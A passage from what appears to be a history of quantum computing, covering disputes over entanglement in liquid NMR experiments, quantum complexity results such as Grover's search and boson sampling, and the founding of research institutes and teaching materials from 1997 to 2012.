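In the two-qubit experiments, ε was about 11,000 times below the bound, and in the factoring of 15 it was about 110 times below. At around 14 qubits, ε exceeds the bound, but this doesn't prove that the states are entangled. Braunstein and colleagues could guarantee the existence of entangled states only when ε is above 1/(1 + 2^(N/2)), which is 1/129 for 14 qubits. As N grows, the ε of the usual NMR method shrinks much faster than this threshold.

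Some published claims were therefore false. One group had announced an entangled state of three nuclei and another the teleportation of a quantum state between nuclei, but Schack and Caves showed that correlations between ordinary spinning tops could account for every state in both experiments. Vandersypen and colleagues accepted this in their own paper. Braunstein and colleagues suggested that NMR experiments were only simulations of quantum computations, but stressed that they had not proved this, because a gate might do something to unentangled states that no classical process could.

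### Classical tops and exponential costs

Schack and Caves tested this possibility by trying to describe the gates classically as well. In their model, each molecule is a set of N tops that point in random directions with certain probabilities. A single-qubit gate rotates a top. A gate that can entangle qubits is harder to describe, because the obvious rule for it contains negative probabilities. Adding noise removes them, but the model's signal then shrinks at every such gate in a way that real NMR signals don't. It falls to 1/9 of its previous strength with two qubits and to 1/33 with three.

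The model can postpone the loss by starting with a second, hidden set of tops that are less random than the visible ones, and using up the difference. With a cautious estimate of ε, this covers five entangling gates on two qubits or three on three qubits. That is enough for the teleportation experiment but not for Jones and Mosca's two-qubit experiment, which used 15 such gates and whose signal faded much more slowly than the model predicts. With seven qubits, the model would lose all but 1/8,193 of the signal at the first entangling gate, so it can't explain the factoring of 15 either. Other classical models might do better, so this doesn't prove the experiment was quantum, and *Local Realistic Model for the Dynamics of Bulk-Ensemble NMR Information Processing* later proposed one. Schack and Caves guessed that every classical model would eventually lose signal, and that the power of quantum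 computing comes from what entangling gates do rather than from entanglement itself.

Linden and Popescu (1999), in *Good dynamics versus bad kinematics. Is entanglement needed for quantum computation?*, asked whether pseudo-pure states could ever give an exponential speed-up. The "good dynamics" are the gates, which NMR performs correctly, and the "bad kinematics" are the noisy states. A run on a pseudo-pure state gives the right answer with probability about ε, so the algorithm needs about 1/ε runs, or at least that many molecules. They proved that if the state never becomes entangled during an algorithm like Shor's, ε can be at most 1/(1 + 2ᵐ), where m is the number of qubits that hold the function's value. For a 1,000-bit number, the algorithm would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs. This kind of speed-up on pseudo-pure states therefore requires entanglement, contrary to what some defenders of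 NMR had suggested.

Even if larger NMR states were entangled, ε would still fall as N/2ᴺ. A calculation on 100 qubits would need at least 6 × 10³² molecules, billions of times more than a sample contains. This seems to me the decisive objection to factoring with liquid NMR, however one defines a "true" quantum computer.

### One clean qubit

Linden and Popescu's result applies only to pseudo-pure states. A year earlier, in *On the Power of One Bit of Quantum Information* (1998), Knill and Laflamme had asked what a computer could do if one qubit started in a known state and all the others were completely random. A warm liquid can imitate that starting state without the exponential loss, because the surplus of a single nucleus doesn't shrink as the molecule grows.

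Such a machine can estimate the amplitude for a quantum circuit to leave a string of bits unchanged, averaged over all strings. A Hadamard gate puts the clean qubit into a superposition, and the circuit then acts on the random qubits only if the clean one is 1. The average signal from the clean qubit gives the answer, and the number of runs needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of random qubits. If the circuit simulates a material for a time t, repeating the estimate for many values of t reveals the material's energy levels. Knill and Laflamme knew of no efficient classical method for this.

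They also found that the machine is strictly weaker than an ordinary quantum computer if the circuit is a black box, and that it can't correct its errors because it has no supply of fresh qubits. But their model made it harder to dismiss noisy machines as classical. Biham, Brassard and colleagues (2003), in *Quantum Computing Without Entanglement*, later proved that a small quantum advantage survives with no entanglement and almost total noise. After a fixed number of runs of the black box in Simon's problem, the quantum answer is more reliable than the best classical one. *Studies on the Role of Entanglement in Mixed-state Quantum Computation* (2008) proposed that the resource behind such machines might be discord, a kind of non-classical correlation that unentangled states can also have.

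### Seven qubits and after

The NMR pioneers started without money from code-breakers. Gershenfeld and Chuang thanked an MIT Media Lab consortium, and *Nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy*, a companion to Cory and colleagues' paper, credits the National Science Foundation. *A Desktop Bulk Spin Computer* (Harris, 2002) describes a larger project that Stanford, IBM, Berkeley and MIT began within months, in August 1997, in which the MIT group looked into machines with hundreds of qubits. DARPA paid for the factoring experiment, which used seven qubits.

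NMR gave the field practice in controlling several coupled qubits through hundreds of operations, at a time when ion traps could barely control two qubits. In his doctoral thesis, *Experimental Quantum Computation with Nuclear Spins in Liquid Solution*, Vandersypen (2001) called the limits on scaling "well-understood" and expected the techniques for shaping pulses and cancelling unwanted couplings to be useful in other hardware. Vandersypen went on to Delft, and Chuang joined a $3 million DARPA project on how to design larger quantum computers. SpaceNews introduced the project by citing the NMR machine as proof that simple quantum computers already existed.

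Liquid NMR remained useful for trying out algorithms, but the registers hardly grew. A recent experiment, *Variational quantum algorithm for node embedding*, still starts from a pseudo-pure state. It used four of the seven qubits its molecule could provide.

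## Complexity theory for machines that did not exist, 1993–2020

While NMR registers stayed at about seven qubits, theorists were proving results about quantum computers of every size, because they could work out on paper how the number of steps in an algorithm grows with the length of its input. Some of their results have stood for thirty years, but others lost most of their interest when somebody found a better classical algorithm.

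### What BQP contains

A yes-or-no problem belongs to BQP (bounded-error quantum polynomial time) if a quantum computer can solve it in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error on any input. The choice of a third hardly matters, because running the algorithm 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than 1 in 3,000. Andrew Yao showed in 1993 that circuits of quantum gates and quantum Turing machines can simulate each other with only polynomial extra work, so the choice between these designs matters little too.

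*Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) showed that a BQP algorithm can use another BQP algorithm as a subroutine. Any scratch work the subroutine leaves behind would spoil interference, so it repeats its calculation until the answer is almost certain, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to erase everything else.

P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and BPP is the same for a computer that can also make random choices. NP contains the problems for which an ordinary computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. One example is deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, where the proof is the colouring. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Factoring,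 phrased as a yes-or-no question, is in NP but probably not NP-complete. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory.

| Statement | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Everything in BPP is in BQP | Proved |
| Everything in BQP is in PSPACE | Proved |
| Some problems in BQP are not in BPP | Believed |
| NP-complete problems are not in BQP | Believed |
| Some problems in BQP are not in NP | Believed |

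The proof of the second line uses the routes from the two-gate example. To find the probability of a result, an ordinary computer can work out the amplitude of one route, add it to a running total, and reuse the memory for the next route. This takes little memory but exponential time, because there are exponentially many routes. The second line is also why nobody has proved the third. P lies inside BPP and BQP lies inside PSPACE, so a proof that BQP is larger than BPP would also show that P and PSPACE differ, which is a famous unsolved problem. Most of the proven results therefore concern black boxes like Simon's.

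### Grover's search

Lov Grover, who like Shor worked at Bell Labs, considered a search problem with no structure. Exactly one of N items meets some condition, and the items are in random order. An ordinary computer has to check N/2 of them on average. Grover (1996) showed in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* that a quantum computer would need only about √N steps.

Grover's algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all the items. Each step reverses the sign of the wanted item's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average. With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2, and reversing the sign of the wanted one makes it −1/2. The average is now 1/4. Reflecting about 1/4 turns 1/2 into 0 and −1/2 into 1, so a single step finds the item with certainty.

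With more items, the unwanted ones still share the same amplitude, so two numbers describe the state and it can be drawn as an arrow of length 1. The horizontal axis stands for an equal superposition of the unwanted items and the vertical axis for the wanted one. The arrow starts at a small angle θ above the horizontal, where sin θ = 1/√N. Reversing the sign of the wanted item's amplitude reflects the arrow in the horizontal axis, and the second operation reflects it in the line along which it started. *Searching in Grover's Algorithm* explains the key fact, that two reflections make a rotation by twice the angle between their lines. Each step therefore turns the arrow by 2θ towards the vertical, and after t steps the probability of finding the item is sin²((2t + 1)θ).

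For a million items, θ is about 0.001 radians, and the arrow reaches the vertical after about 785 steps. A step may take two look-ups, one to examine the item and one to erase the scratch work. The search therefore takes at most about 1,570 look-ups, while an ordinary computer needs 500,000 on average.

Running the algorithm for longer makes the result worse, since the arrow keeps turning. After 1,570 steps it is almost horizontal again and the search nearly always fails. Grover had shown only that some number of steps below √(2N) gives at least an even chance of success. Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, found that the chance at √(2N) steps is below 9.5%. It is also easy to run too many steps when the number of items that meet the condition is unknown. For about a million items (2²⁰), 804 steps almost always find a single wanted item, but if there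 are four, they succeed less than once in a million times. Boyer and colleagues solved this by choosing the number of steps at random from a range that grows after each failure.

### Why nothing can search faster

Bennett and colleagues found the limit on quantum search before Grover found his algorithm, and published their proof in a journal in 1997. Suppose an algorithm makes T look-ups in a list of N items, none of which is the wanted one. At each look-up, its squared amplitudes on the items add up to at most 1. Over the whole run they add up to at most T, so at least one item receives a total of no more than T/N.

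If that item becomes the wanted one, the computation changes only in the part of the state that is looking it up. Each look-up moves the final state by at most 2√q, where q is the squared amplitude of that part, and later gates can't increase this distance because quantum operations preserve the distance between two states. Over T look-ups, the total effect is largest when q is 1/N every time, which gives a distance of at most 2T/√N. Detecting the item reliably requires a distance comparable to 1, so T must be at least on the order of √N.

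The argument also shows the source of the quantum gain. The distance grows in proportion to the number of look-ups, and probability is the square of amplitude, so the chance of success after k look-ups is about 4k²/N. For a million items and 100 look-ups, this is about 4%, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary computer.

Bennett and colleagues showed that even a quantum computer could not solve NP-complete problems quickly by brute force. A problem with 100 yes-or-no variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible solutions, which an ordinary computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try. Grover's algorithm would take around 2⁵⁰ steps, or roughly two weeks at that speed, but with 200 variables it would also need about 40 trillion years. The researchers stressed that they had not proved that NP-complete problems lie outside BQP, the class of problems quantum computers can solve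 efficiently. But a fast quantum algorithm would have to use the structure of the particular problem, as a classical one would. They also proved that a quantum computer needs exponentially many look-ups to reverse a random permutation, which suggested that some codes could survive quantum attacks.

### Quantum proofs and the polynomial hierarchy

In QMA, the quantum version of NP, the proof is a quantum state, and a quantum computer checks it with a small chance of error. Kitaev showed that estimating the lowest energy of a system of qubits that interact only in small groups is as hard as any problem in QMA. A quantum computer therefore probably can't efficiently find the lowest energy of every material, although simulating materials is among its most promising uses. *Quantum NP*, a survey from the early 2000s, proves that QMA contains BQP and lies inside PP, a class between BQP and PSPACE.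 It describes this as "almost all that is known" about how QMA and BQP relate to ordinary classes.

Another open question was whether BQP lies inside the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP to questions such as "is there a smaller circuit that gives the same output for every input?" Each level adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". In 2009 Aaronson proposed a test problem called Forrelation. Two black boxes, f and g, assign +1 or −1 to every string of n bits. Either both are random and unrelated, or g tends to match the signs of the amplitudes produced by starting with amplitudes proportional to f and applying a Hadamard gate to every qubit. With one query, a quantum computer can tell the cases apart better than by guessing, while an ordinary computer needs about 2^(n/2)/n queries.

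In 2018 Ran Raz and Avishay Tal proved that no machine in the polynomial hierarchy can solve a slightly harder version of this problem. Such a machine's advantage over guessing is exponentially small, according to *The Acrobatics of BQP* (Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer, 2021). The result is strong evidence that quantum computers can solve problems outside the whole hierarchy, but the proof applies only to black-box problems.

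### Hardness without an answer to check

The evidence that quantum computers are faster still rested mainly on factoring, but somebody could find a fast classical way to factor without upsetting anything else in complexity theory. In *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics*, Aaronson and Arkhipov (2010) looked for a task whose classical solution would have much wider consequences. They chose the task of producing random samples with the right probabilities, rather than computing a single answer.

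In a scheme called boson sampling, n identical photons pass through a network of partly reflecting mirrors, and detectors record where they come out. The amplitude for a given set of exits is a sum with one term for each way of matching photons to exits. Two photons meeting at one mirror can leave by different exits in two ways. If the amplitudes for these are 1/2 and −1/2, they cancel, and the photons always leave by the same exit. With n photons the sum has n! terms, about 10³² for n = 30. This sum is the permanent of a matrix, which is like a determinant without the minus signs.

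For ordinary balls falling through pegs, all the matrix entries are positive, and a computer can estimate the permanent quickly. With negative or complex entries, cancellation makes even a rough estimate #P-hard. #P is the class of counting problems, such as counting the valid colourings of a map. A machine that could solve them could solve everything in the polynomial hierarchy.

Suppose a classical program could produce the samples exactly from a string of random bits. The probability of a particular output is the fraction of strings that lead to it. To estimate this fraction, one adds random conditions, each of which half of all strings meet, and uses an NP solver to check whether any string that gives the output meets them all. If the answer changes to no after about 40 conditions, about 2⁴⁰ strings give the output. Because the probability is the square of a permanent, a low level of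 the hierarchy could then solve #P-hard problems. The hierarchy would collapse to its third level, which most complexity theorists consider nearly as unlikely as P = NP.

This trick doesn't work on the photons themselves, because a quantum device has no string r to fix in advance. Running the device many times doesn't help either, because each output is too rare to measure its frequency. So even though the device can't solve #P-hard problems, imitating it is hard without the ability to solve them. Michael Bremner, Richard Jozsa and Dan Shepherd independently reached a similar result for IQP circuits, whose gates can be applied in any order. *IQP circuits for 2-Forrelation* (2026) later showed that even these circuits can solve the problem that Raz and Tal used.

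Real devices lose photons and cannot sample exactly, so a fair comparison must allow a classical program small errors too. But those errors could fall on the one output that matters. Aaronson and Arkhipov therefore hid the hard problem by placing a random matrix inside a much larger random network, so that the program cannot identify the output that corresponds to it and has to get most outputs roughly right. The argument then needs two conjectures: that permanents of random matrices are #P-hard to approximate, and that they are rarely very close to zero.

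For exact permanents over finite number systems, a proof shows that calculating them for random matrices is as hard as for the worst cases. To find the permanent of a hard n × n matrix A, one picks a random matrix B and calculates the permanents of A + B, A + 2B, A + 3B and so on. Each of these matrices looks random on its own, but their permanents all lie on one polynomial of degree n in the multiplier. With n + 1 values one can reconstruct the polynomial and read off its value at 0, which is the permanent of A. The proof does not extend to approximate permanents, because small errors in the values can become enormous in the reconstruction, and nobody has found a way round this.

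Google's group preferred random circuits on a grid of superconducting qubits, which were easier to build but had weaker theory behind them. Circuits can't be added as matrices can, so Bouland, Fefferman and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling*, combined every gate of a hard circuit with a random gate and undid a fraction of each random gate. Undoing almost nothing leaves a circuit that looks random, and undoing everything restores the hard one. After a small approximation, the output probability is a polynomial in that fraction, so the hard circuit's probability can be reconstructed from those of the random-looking circuits, as with permanents. A method that calculated this probability for at least 8/9 of such random circuits would therefore solve the hardest cases too. Like the result for permanents, this covers only nearly exact values,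 and Bouland and colleagues called it necessary but not sufficient. Random circuits had one advantage over photons, since others had already proved that most of their output probabilities are not tiny.

*Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) still listed approximate sampling as the most pressing open problem. In *Complexity-Theoretic Foundations of Quantum Supremacy Experiments* (2016), Aaronson and Chen had shown one reason it is difficult. The argument for exact sampling still works if every computer in it has access to the same black box, but no argument with that property can succeed for approximate sampling.

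Checking the samples was another weakness. With 50 qubits there are about 10¹⁵ possible outputs, so an experiment will hardly ever produce the same one twice. A supercomputer can calculate the ideal probabilities of the outputs that did occur and check whether they tend to be large, which is roughly what Google's cross-entropy test does. Bouland and colleagues constructed a distribution that scores almost perfectly on this test but is far from the correct one. Aaronson and Chen instead defined the task as passing a test, in which at least two-thirds of the outputs must have above-median probability. Random guessing achieves half, and an ideal quantum computer about 85%. They showed that this task is hard for classical computers, but only by assuming that another problem about random circuits is hard.

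### The agenda of 2002

In January 2002 the NSF brought theorists to Elmsford, New York, for two days to list what they didn't know. Bennett, Shor and Vazirani came, and so did Heiligman, then at the NSA. Their report, *Theory of Quantum Computing and Communication*, asked the NSF for a new programme and listed dozens of questions. Some of the main ones have fared as follows:

| Question in 2002 | Answer since then |
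| --- | --- |
| How many look-ups does it take to find out whether a list of N items contains a duplicate? | About N^(2/3) (2003) |
| How many qubits must two people exchange to learn whether their sets, drawn from n items, overlap? | About √n (2003) |
| Can entangled signals carry more ordinary information through a channel than separate ones? | Yes, for some channels (2008) |
| How powerful are proofs in which a quantum computer can question the prover? | Exactly as powerful as PSPACE (2009) |
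| Is BQP inside the polynomial hierarchy? | Not for black boxes (2018), otherwise open |
| Does it matter if two separate provers share entanglement? | Yes, enormously (2020) |
| Is there a fast quantum algorithm for telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels? | None known |
| Is there one for finding short vectors in a lattice? | None known |

MIP* = RE, a theorem about entangled provers, is the most surprising of these results. An ordinary computer with limited time questions two provers who know everything but can't talk to each other. If the provers share entanglement, they can convince the computer that any program that eventually stops will do so. No computer can decide for every program whether it stops. The theorem also refuted Alain Connes's 1976 conjecture in pure mathematics.

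Theorists did best with questions about look-ups, messages and proofs, and much worse at finding new fast algorithms, which most people wanted from them. Their failure to find one for lattice problems was useful, because designers of replacement codes came to rely on it. Aaronson and colleagues write that from the early 2000s few papers addressed the central questions about BQP directly, perhaps because it had become too hard to say anything new.

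Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, count at least seventy quantum algorithms with some scaling advantage. Neven runs Google's quantum laboratory, so he has an interest in a long list, and the count doesn't separate exponential gains from much smaller ones like Grover's. Exponential gains on problems that people cared about before quantum computing remain rare outside factoring, related problems and simulating physics.

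### Recommendations without a quantum computer

Machine learning seemed to be an exception. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products. It works on a table of customers and products and assumes that a few basic tastes explain most of the preferences. Its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size, while every classical method known at the time took exponentially longer.

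Aaronson asked Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum one for recommending products, but in 2018 she found one that did. The quantum algorithm needs the data stored in a structure that lets it load a customer's row as the amplitudes of a quantum state. Tang noticed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick an entry from the row with probability proportional to the entry's square, just as measuring the state would. These samples are enough to estimate customers' basic tastes and choose a product. Her algorithm eliminated the exponential quantum advantage, but its first version was slow in practice, so a smaller advantage could remain.

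Tang and others soon "dequantized" several more machine-learning algorithms that relied on a few patterns explaining most of the data. But a 2009 quantum algorithm by Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd for solving large systems of linear equations still has no fast classical counterpart in general, because the equations need not have such a simple pattern.

Tang's algorithm was one of several gains that classical computer science made from quantum research. In 2003 Kerenidis and Ronald de Wolf studied codes for ordinary data that allow any bit to be recovered by reading only two positions. They showed that one quantum query can replace the two readings, and used limits on quantum information to prove that such codes must be exponentially long. Raz and Tal's theorem is essentially a result about ordinary circuits with few layers, and *A stochastic calculus approach to the oracle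 separation of BQP and PH* (Wu, 2020) simplified its proof using Brownian motion.

### Why some results lasted

One explanation for the results that lasted is that the physics was already settled and the model of the machine was precise. This fits the limit on search very well, because the proof uses little more than the fact that quantum operations preserve the distance between states. The proof therefore applies to ions, superconductors and any future hardware, provided quantum mechanics is exactly right on this point. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Lloyd showed that if quantum mechanics were slightly nonlinear, quantum computers could in principle solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. No experiment has found such a nonlinearity.

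But Kerenidis and Prakash relied on the same physics and an equally precise model, and their algorithm is still correct. The belief that classical computers couldn't match it had never been proved, and it turned out to be false. The advantage of Shor's algorithm is also unproved, though nobody has found a fast classical algorithm to match it. For search, theorists could prove what both quantum and classical computers can do. Proofs that cover both exist mainly for black-box problems, and real problems have structure that a clever classical algorithm may exploit.

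A precise model also has to resemble the machines people build, which was the issue in the dispute over the threshold theorem. The proof that exact boson sampling is hard for classical computers will remain correct, but every real device loses some photons, and the argument that such devices are hard to simulate still depends on the conjectures.

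## Institutes, textbooks and summer schools, 1997–2012

In 1996, a student who wanted to work on quantum information had no obvious place to start. Physics departments taught quantum mechanics but not complexity classes, and computer science departments did the reverse. The research was spread across physics journals, conference proceedings and drafts that people e-mailed to their friends. By 2012, the same student could read a standard textbook, attend a yearly summer school, take a graduate degree in the field and apply to several institutes for a first job.

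### Caltech's theory institute

John Preskill was a particle theorist who had expected to spend his career interpreting results from the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas. Its cancellation in 1993 left him "in a mood to think about different things", he recalls in *John Preskill* (Zierler 2021). He knew that Feynman had been interested in quantum computers but hadn't seen the point of them himself. About a month after Shor's discovery, Artur Ekert visited Caltech and described the algorithm. Preskill and Jeff Kimble, who did experiments with single atoms and photons, started holding joint group meetings, which they called the Quantum Computing Club.

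DARPA gave Kimble, Preskill and three colleagues a five-year grant, then cut it after two years when a new programme manager arrived. By then the money had helped Kimble with his first teleportation experiment, and Preskill had learned that a theorist could use a grant to hire people. He asked colleagues whom to invite for a long visit, and Richard Jozsa suggested Alexei Kitaev, a young Russian who had impressed him at a conference in Japan. Kitaev came to Caltech in 1997 and on the first day explained his idea of computing with anyons. Preskill had worked on both anyons and error correction, but it had never occurred to him that the two were connected. Kitaev returned the next year on DARPA's money, and he and Preskill taught a course on quantum computing.

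According to Caltech, the National Science Foundation (NSF) also asked Preskill and Kimble, among others, to organize its 1999 workshop. They told the agency that the field needed stable funding, and they were among the first to receive it. They proposed a centre for theory and experiment. The programme manager, Mike Foster, wanted only the theory, so in September 2000 Caltech opened the Institute for Quantum Information (IQI) with $5 million from the NSF over five years. The institute had no rooms of its own until the head of the engineering division found it some.

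A million dollars a year can pay for many theorists but little laboratory equipment. Preskill copied particle theory groups, which hired the best young people for a few years and let them choose their own problems. He deliberately put computer scientists in the same offices as physicists. The institute's first hire was Kitaev, as a senior research associate. The post had a professor's standing but no teaching duties, the grant paid for it, and a committee could approve it without the full procedure for appointing a professor. Preskill says he could get almost any postdoc he wanted because hardly anyone else was competing for them.

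Former postdocs describe the institute in similar terms. Guifré Vidal, quoted in Shamout's *Quantum's Hub*, remembered Preskill's "hands-off approach", and Dave Bacon said it felt as if the whole field was passing through and giving talks outside his office. Liang Jiang recalled that people talked so much in group meetings that Preskill had to limit them to one minute each. These postdocs did well and remember the institute fondly, but the NSF's award records, which Grantome reproduces, support their main points. In roughly its first seven years, the institute had about 190 visitors, 70 of them graduate students from other universities. From 2008 to 2014, it appointed 25 postdocs for one to three years each. Thirteen went on to faculty posts, and all the others were still doing research in the field.

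Caltech's theory institute gained experiments eleven years late, when it became part of a larger institute in 2011. In October 2010 the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation had given Caltech $5 million to establish this larger Institute for Quantum Information and Matter (Moore Foundation's *Institute for Quantum Information and Matter*). Preskill told Caltech that this seed money gave the group the confidence to enter an NSF competition with more than 50 proposals for one or two new centres. The group won $12.6 million over five years.

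### Waterloo's larger bet

In 2000 Mike Lazaridis, whose company made the BlackBerry, pledged 100 million Canadian dollars, about a third of his wealth, to create the Perimeter Institute, an independent centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario. A year later, according to Quantum Valley Investments' *Timeline*, he persuaded the University of Waterloo to set up an Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC) nearby. Lazaridis and his business partner own Quantum Valley Investments, so this is the donor's own account.

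Raymond Laflamme and Michele Mosca founded the Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC) in 2002. Laflamme, who had helped prove the threshold theorem, came from Los Alamos, and Mosca had worked on one of the first NMR algorithms. The institute began in two small offices, according to its *Annual Report* (2012). It spent its first five years recruiting theorists, who were cheaper to equip, and the next five using their reputation to attract experimenters.

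Lazaridis and his wife Ophelia had given C$33.3 million by 2004, and matching from other sources raised this to C$100 million. The first gift was C$3 million according to his timeline, but C$6 million, with another C$3 million from Ontario, according to the University of Waterloo's *Chronology*. By 2012 the couple had given IQC more than C$105 million, and Ontario and the federal government had each promised C$50 million. Most of the public money went into a C$300 million project that IQC launched in 2008, with C$80 million for a building, C$20 million for equipment, up to C$100 million for staff and training, and C$100 million for an endowment to cover later running costs.

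IQC couldn't appoint professors by itself. According to Industry Canada (2013), the federal department that paid the C$50 million, in its evaluation of the grant, every professor held a post in one of six ordinary departments, from chemistry to computer science, and that department decided on promotion and tenure. IQC's director could only comment. Membership of the institute lasted five years and then came up for renewal. A physicist hired this way had to satisfy other physicists, and would still have a job if interest in quantum computing faded. Students in the graduate programme, which began in 2009–10, had to meet the requirements of their home faculty as well as take the quantum courses. About 120 people applied each year for 20 to 25 places.

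IQC hired professors more slowly than it had planned. In 2006 it had 11 and planned to have 25 to 30, along with 50 postdocs, by 2009 (Research Money's *Ontario government commits $100 million to Waterloo Institutes*). In 2009–10 it had 18 professors and 20 postdocs. Over the next four years the number of postdocs rose to 46 and the number of graduate students from 48 to 104, but the number of professors rose only to 20. Most of the growth was therefore in postdocs and students, who would soon need jobs elsewhere. The evaluators' interviewees said that competition for senior researchers was fierce and that IQC was right not to lower its standards.

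| | IQI, Caltech | IQC, Waterloo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First large funding | US$5 million over five years, from the NSF | C$100 million by 2004, a third of it from the Lazaridises |
| Research | Theory only until 2011 | Theory first, then experiments |
| Professors | 4 leading it, 2008–14 | 20 in 2013–14 |
| Postdocs | 25 appointed in six years | 46 at one time |
| Graduate students | 11 with NSF support, 2008–14 | 104 in 2013–14 |
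| Papers | About 40 a year | 152 in 2011 |
| Alumni | 34 former postdocs in faculty or national laboratory posts by 2014 | 40 alumni in faculty posts by 2024 |

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because IQI counted only postdocs and staff scientists, while IQC counted alumni of every kind. But IQI's record is remarkable for an institute of its size. It had the advantage of starting when many new PhDs had almost nowhere else to go.

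Oxford's contribution is easier to see in people than in budgets. Ekert's group became the Centre for Quantum Computation in the late 1990s. Ekert had brought the news of Shor's algorithm to Caltech, and Mosca took his doctorate at Oxford before going to Waterloo. In 2007 Ekert became the first director of the Centre for Quantum Technologies in Singapore, which the Singapore government funded as a long-term research centre. In its *Annual Report 2012* (2012), he wrote that the environment helped the centre keep good people, and he hoped it would last "another five years and more".

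### What a student could read

The same small group of researchers wrote the teaching material. Preskill began a Caltech course on quantum computation in 1997 and put his lecture notes and homework problems on the web for free. The notes start with how to describe a quantum system when one can observe only part of it, a topic that ordinary physics courses tended to rush through. The study of noise, entanglement and error correction depends on it.

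In 2000 Cambridge University Press published *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang. Both had done NMR experiments. Chuang had worked on Grover's search algorithm, and Nielsen had worked with Laflamme on a teleportation experiment that Schack and Caves later explained with classical tops. After an overview, one chapter teaches quantum mechanics to computer scientists and another teaches computer science to physicists. The book then covers circuits, the Fourier transform and search, followed by hardware, noise, error correction and the theory of information. An appendix covers the number theory behind RSA.

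Tens of thousands of later papers cite *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, far more than cite most of the discoveries it describes. Its coverage of hardware is dated, since it treats ion traps and NMR at length but superconducting circuits, which IBM and Google later chose, only briefly. The theory has needed much less revision. Textbooks about a technology still being developed are normally out of date within ten years, but the main text of the 2010 anniversary edition was almost the same because the book is mostly about mathematics that doesn't depend on the hardware.

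The book also spread a common notation, the circuit diagram, in which each qubit is a horizontal line and each gate is a symbol on one or more lines, read from left to right. Deutsch had drawn such diagrams in 1989. In 1995 nine researchers from both fields, including Shor, Bennett and DiVincenzo, showed how to build any operation on qubits from controlled-NOT gates and gates on single qubits. After that, experimenters and theorists could use a diagram to divide the work without having to master each other's half. Experimenters worked out which laser or radio pulses would produce each gate, while theorists worked out what the gates did together and how many were necessary.

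The exercises taught people to think in both ways at once. In one, the reader has to show that putting a Hadamard gate on each qubit before and after a controlled-NOT gate gives another controlled-NOT with the control and target exchanged. The exchange is visible when the control starts in the state + and the target in the state −, which are 0 + 1 and 0 − 1 apart from a constant factor. Flipping the target turns 0 − 1 into 1 − 0, which is the same state with its sign reversed. The gate flips the target only in the part of the superposition where the control is 1, so the reversed sign changes the control from 0 + 1 to 0 − 1 and leaves the target as it was.

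A controlled-NOT gate can change its control qubit, which surprises anyone trained on ordinary logic circuits, where the gate leaves the control unchanged. A physicist can verify this by multiplying four-by-four matrices and still not see why it matters. The effect lets phase errors travel from the target back to the control, which is why Shor had to redesign syndrome measurement. A student who had worked this out as an exercise was ready to read his paper on fault tolerance.

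### Where people met and what they read first

Physicists publish in journals, while computer scientists publish mainly in conference proceedings, and conference committees can turn down a paper like Simon's because they have seen enough of the subject. Both groups used the arXiv, a free website for papers that no referee has yet approved, which opened a quantum physics section, quant-ph, at the end of 1994. The section opened just too late for Shor's first draft, which Kitaev had been unable to get. Kitaev posted his own proof on the arXiv, where Preskill, who had heard of him only indirectly, read it and was "blown away". The invitation to Caltech followed. This is one case, and the recommendation from Jozsa came first, but it shows that the arXiv could help a researcher in Moscow with no connections get noticed.

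The meetings grew in the same period. The summer workshops in Turin, which had begun with a handful of people, brought early researchers together for a week or more, and an Italian electronics company helped pay for them. The Quantum Information Processing conference (QIP) first met in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998 and has met nearly every year since, including in Waterloo in 2004 and Singapore in 2011. It selects talks competitively, as computer science conferences do, but it doesn't publish proceedings, so speakers can still send their papers to a physics journal or a computer science conference, whichever counts towards a job in their department.

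The Canadian Summer School on Quantum Information held its twelfth annual session at IQC in June 2012, according to an announcement in *Monthly Archives* (2012). IQC also ran schools for undergraduates and high-school students, partly to recruit for its own graduate programme.

### What anyone counted

Canada's National Research Council found that the number of publications in the field worldwide rose by 300% between 2000 and 2009, according to Industry Canada. Some of that increase reflects the growth of science in general, especially in China, and the figure doesn't show which institute, book or website was responsible. Citations show that people used Nielsen and Chuang's textbook, but they don't show that it made the field grow, because a field with so many new students would have settled on some textbook anyway.

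Jobs are better evidence that the subject had become a career. Academic Tree counted seven former IQI postdocs in permanent or tenure-track posts in 2005. The number rose to 16 about three years later and 34 by 2014. Of those 34, only 13 were in the United States, while nine were in Europe, six in Canada, and six in Asia, Australia and the Middle East. The NSF had justified the award partly by the need to ensure American leadership, but more than half of the people it helped to place were strengthening universities in other countries. This was probably the most useful result for the field as a whole, because each former postdoc could start a course.

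These numbers can't measure how much the institute added, because Preskill chose people who already looked exceptional, and many of them would have found good posts anyway. He thinks founding IQI was probably his most important contribution to science. He may be right, but a fair test would require following the applicants he turned down, and nobody seems to have done this.

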